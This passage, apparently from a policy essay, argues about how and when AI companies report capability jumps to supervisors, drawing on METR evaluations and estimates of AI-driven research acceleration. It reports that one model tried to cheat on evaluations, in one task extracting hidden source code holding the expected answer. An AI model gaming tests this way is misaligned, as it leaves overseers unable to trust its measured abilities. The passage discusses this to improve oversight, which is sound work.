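More frequent deadlines might also lead to worse reports. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating attempts, and a company with a deadline the next morning might have reported the first number it got.

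A quick report can be useful if it states its limits. For Mythos 5, METR ran only 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still concluded, partly from extra evidence Anthropic provided, that the model was probably a normal step along the existing trend. A supervisor could learn a good deal from a two-page notice like that, so the rules should allow more time for the full assessment.

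The objection to triggers is that the company decides whether it has met them. A company could be dishonest, but even an honest one may not be able to tell. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR later estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled from its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cites METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and calculates that AI alone had sped up progress about 1.7 times. The range for the overall pace was 1.3 to 3 times, so people with access to the same data could reasonably disagree about whether the company had reached a threshold of two.

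Outsiders would have had even more trouble seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could be read as showing one large jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added models that Anthropic hadn't released. A supervisor who saw only public models would have had little reason to ask for a report.

Supervisors can partly solve this by choosing triggers that require less judgment, such as the day staff start using a new model or the day a test score passes a set limit. But companies may then try to keep the score under the limit without reducing the risk, and no list of triggers will include every important change. Frequent scheduled reports help more when the triggers miss more changes. Moving from annual to six-monthly reports cuts the average lag before a jump is reported by about three weeks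 if triggers catch three quarters of the jumps, and by more than two months if they catch only a quarter.
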